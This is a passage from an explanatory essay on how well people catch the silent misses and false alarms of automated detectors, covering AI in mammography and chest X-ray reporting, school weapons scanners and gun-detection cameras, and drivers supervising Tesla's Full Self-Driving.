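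One recent study clearly found the opposite. In many breast screening programmes, two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compares cases in which either AI or a person gave the first opinion. When that opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from AI. For example, if second readers corrected half of the wrong human opinions, they would correct about two-thirds of the wrong AI opinions.

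Even so, overall accuracy was lower with AI (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI wrongly flagged more healthy women. Many of the AI errors that second readers corrected were therefore probably false alarms. Because the comparison combines false alarms and misses, it does not establish that people were better at catching the AI's misses.

The same paper describes a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists as an independent reader. The programme detected about as many cancers as before with half the human readings, but the number of cases that needed further discussion rose by 38%. If the remaining radiologist reads each mammogram before seeing the AI's result, the result cannot bias that reading. This protects against automation bias better than asking people to stay alert, but the radiologist still spends as long reading each mammogram.

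These effects are hard to measure in ordinary practice. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) explains that a clinical trial cannot count the true number of misses, because the radiologist does not know when one has happened. A miss may be discovered only if the patient develops symptoms or a later scan shows the cancer. Experiments avoid this problem by using cases with known diagnoses, but they include far more cancers than radiologists normally see. Radiologists may behave differently when nearly every scan is healthy.

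### Scans that no radiologist reads

Some software reports normal scans without a radiologist. The main argument for this is staff shortages. According to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026), the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. The article proposes letting AI report normal chest X-rays alone and allowing the patient's doctor to request a radiologist's review. The doctor would need a reason to ask, such as symptoms that don't fit a normal X-ray.

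ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues chest X-ray reports by itself only for patients it classifies as healthy. It received European approval for this use in 2022, with a CE mark in class IIb, the second-highest of the EU's risk classes for medical devices. According to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, the certificate covers a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting".

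AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* reports the company's claim that its ChestLink software had processed more than 500,000 X-rays in pilot projects, with a sensitivity of 99% (a miss rate of 1%) and no clinically relevant errors. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) reports that between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show a disease or injury. At those rates, 500,000 X-rays would include 5,000 to 100,000 abnormal ones, and the software would miss 50 to 1,000 of them. The claim of no clinically relevant errors therefore depends on the company's judgement that none of these misses mattered.

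Even when the miss rate is low, a "normal" report can also be unreliable if many of the patients are ill. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (2024) evaluates one device on 522 chest X-rays and cites a Danish hospital study of a similar one. The last two rows of the table follow from their figures.

| | 2024 evaluation | Danish study |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with an abnormality | 12% | 72% |
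| Abnormal X-rays that the software called normal | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| X-rays called normal, per 1,000 | 667 | 85 |
| Share of those that were abnormal | 0.6% | 7.6% |

The Danish software had the lower miss rate, but a "normal" result from it was wrong about 13 times as often, because most of the patients had abnormal X-rays. The 3.1% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from two misses among 64 abnormal X-rays, and the true rate could be from below 1% to about 11%. Many of the abnormalities may have been unimportant, such as old rib fractures, so these figures don't measure how often patients were harmed.

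Hospitals can reduce the number of misses by letting the software clear fewer scans. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* (2024) found that AI could identify half of the normal X-rays while remaining very sensitive to urgent and critical findings. Radiologists would then have 15% fewer chest X-rays to report.

The safety a hospital loses by removing the reader depends on how many of the software's misses the reader would have caught. In the two experiments with known miss rates, readers caught 21% of the unmarked cancers on mammograms and 67% to 79% of the lung cancers labelled "normal". The experiments used different images and tasks, so neither figure applies directly to ChestLink. But both are well above zero, and patients lose that protection when a report is autonomous, unless the treating doctor asks for a review.

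### Weapons scanners and gun-detecting cameras

In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Evolv Technologies, whose scanners check for weapons in more than 800 American schools. Unlike most detectors discussed so far, the scanner does not rely on camera images. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects, as Ferguson (2024) explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. A miss is just as silent, because the guard sees someone walk through without an alarm.

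The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch (18 cm) knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials responded by raising the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If this means half of the people without weapons set off an alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to make about 500 unnecessary searches every morning. Guards who find laptops and water bottles in nearly every search may start to search less thoroughly.

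Evolv told customers that a more sensitive setting it introduced in 2023 would still miss some knives and might require more staff. According to Ferguson, the complaint also alleges that Evolv helped design a test it had advertised as fully independent, and worked with the testers to remove negative results from their report. Schools that relied on the report would have had a poor basis for deciding how many guards they needed.

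The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. The settlement prohibits Evolv from making misleading claims about its scanners' accuracy and lets certain schools cancel their contracts, but it does not set a maximum miss rate.

The shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville on 22 January 2025 involved a different technology, Omnilert's software for detecting guns in surveillance video. A 17-year-old student killed a classmate in the cafeteria and then himself. A school district spokesman said the software had failed to detect the pistol, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025).

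Whether this was a missed object depends on what the cameras recorded. Musa, in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, reports that district officials said the student was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible. The company later told WPLN News that the district had installed the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of those was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. The same camera later triggered an alert when police officers drew their guns.

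If Omnilert is right, the failure was a gap in coverage, not a miss by the software. If the pistol was in view but too small for the software to recognise, the failure was a miss. Omnilert has an interest in the first explanation because a wounded student is suing the company. The police alerts show that the software was running, but not what the camera recorded during the shooting.

Under either explanation, the human check could not have helped. When Omnilert's software detects a possible gun, it sends a picture and a short video to a person, who decides whether the threat is real. It sends nothing otherwise, so the reviewers can reject false alarms but can't find a gun that the software missed unless somebody also watches the ordinary video.

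A false alarm can be dangerous even when a reviewer recognises it. In October 2025, Omnilert's software at Kenwood High School near Baltimore mistook a student's empty bag of crisps for a gun. Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that the district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The principal did not realise it had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed police then handcuffed the student.

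### Drivers who supervise a car

A driver who supervises an automated car has far less time to catch a miss than a radiologist does. Researchers often measure takeover time, which is how long a driver needs to regain control after the car signals them to take over. If the car misses an object, it gives no signal, so the driver has to see the object, notice that the car is not responding and then act. A takeover time measured from a signal would underestimate how long this takes.

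In the earlier example of a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 40 m ahead, the car needs 13.8 m to stop once the brakes act. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 20.8 m before braking starts. A driver who starts to react when the pedestrian is 40 m away therefore stops about 5 m short of her. A driver who expects the car to brake by itself, and so starts to react only when the pedestrian is 20 m away, hits her at full speed. An analyst who rates a missed pedestrian as easily controllable is assuming that the driver will not wait for the car to brake.

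Drivers sometimes catch such errors. Digital Trends describes a driver who said Tesla's Full Self-Driving did not slow down for a railway crossing in fog while a train was passing. He swerved at the last moment. But drivers tend to become less vigilant when a car handles routine driving well. In the 2018 Uber crash, the operator was not watching the road.

The Fairfield crash of October 2026, in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car on a closed motorway, may be a more extreme case. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD switched on. Investigators have not independently confirmed that the system was active, but the car's data logs could show whether it was. There were cones and flares at the scene, and several emergency vehicles had their lights flashing, according to Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on?*. An attentive driver would have had plenty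 of signs that something was wrong.

Tesla uses a camera inside the car to check whether the driver is paying attention, but this check can also fail to detect inattention. According to Tesla's manual, the monitoring does not activate in poor light, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026, someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses who appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h on a Canadian highway, with two children in the car.
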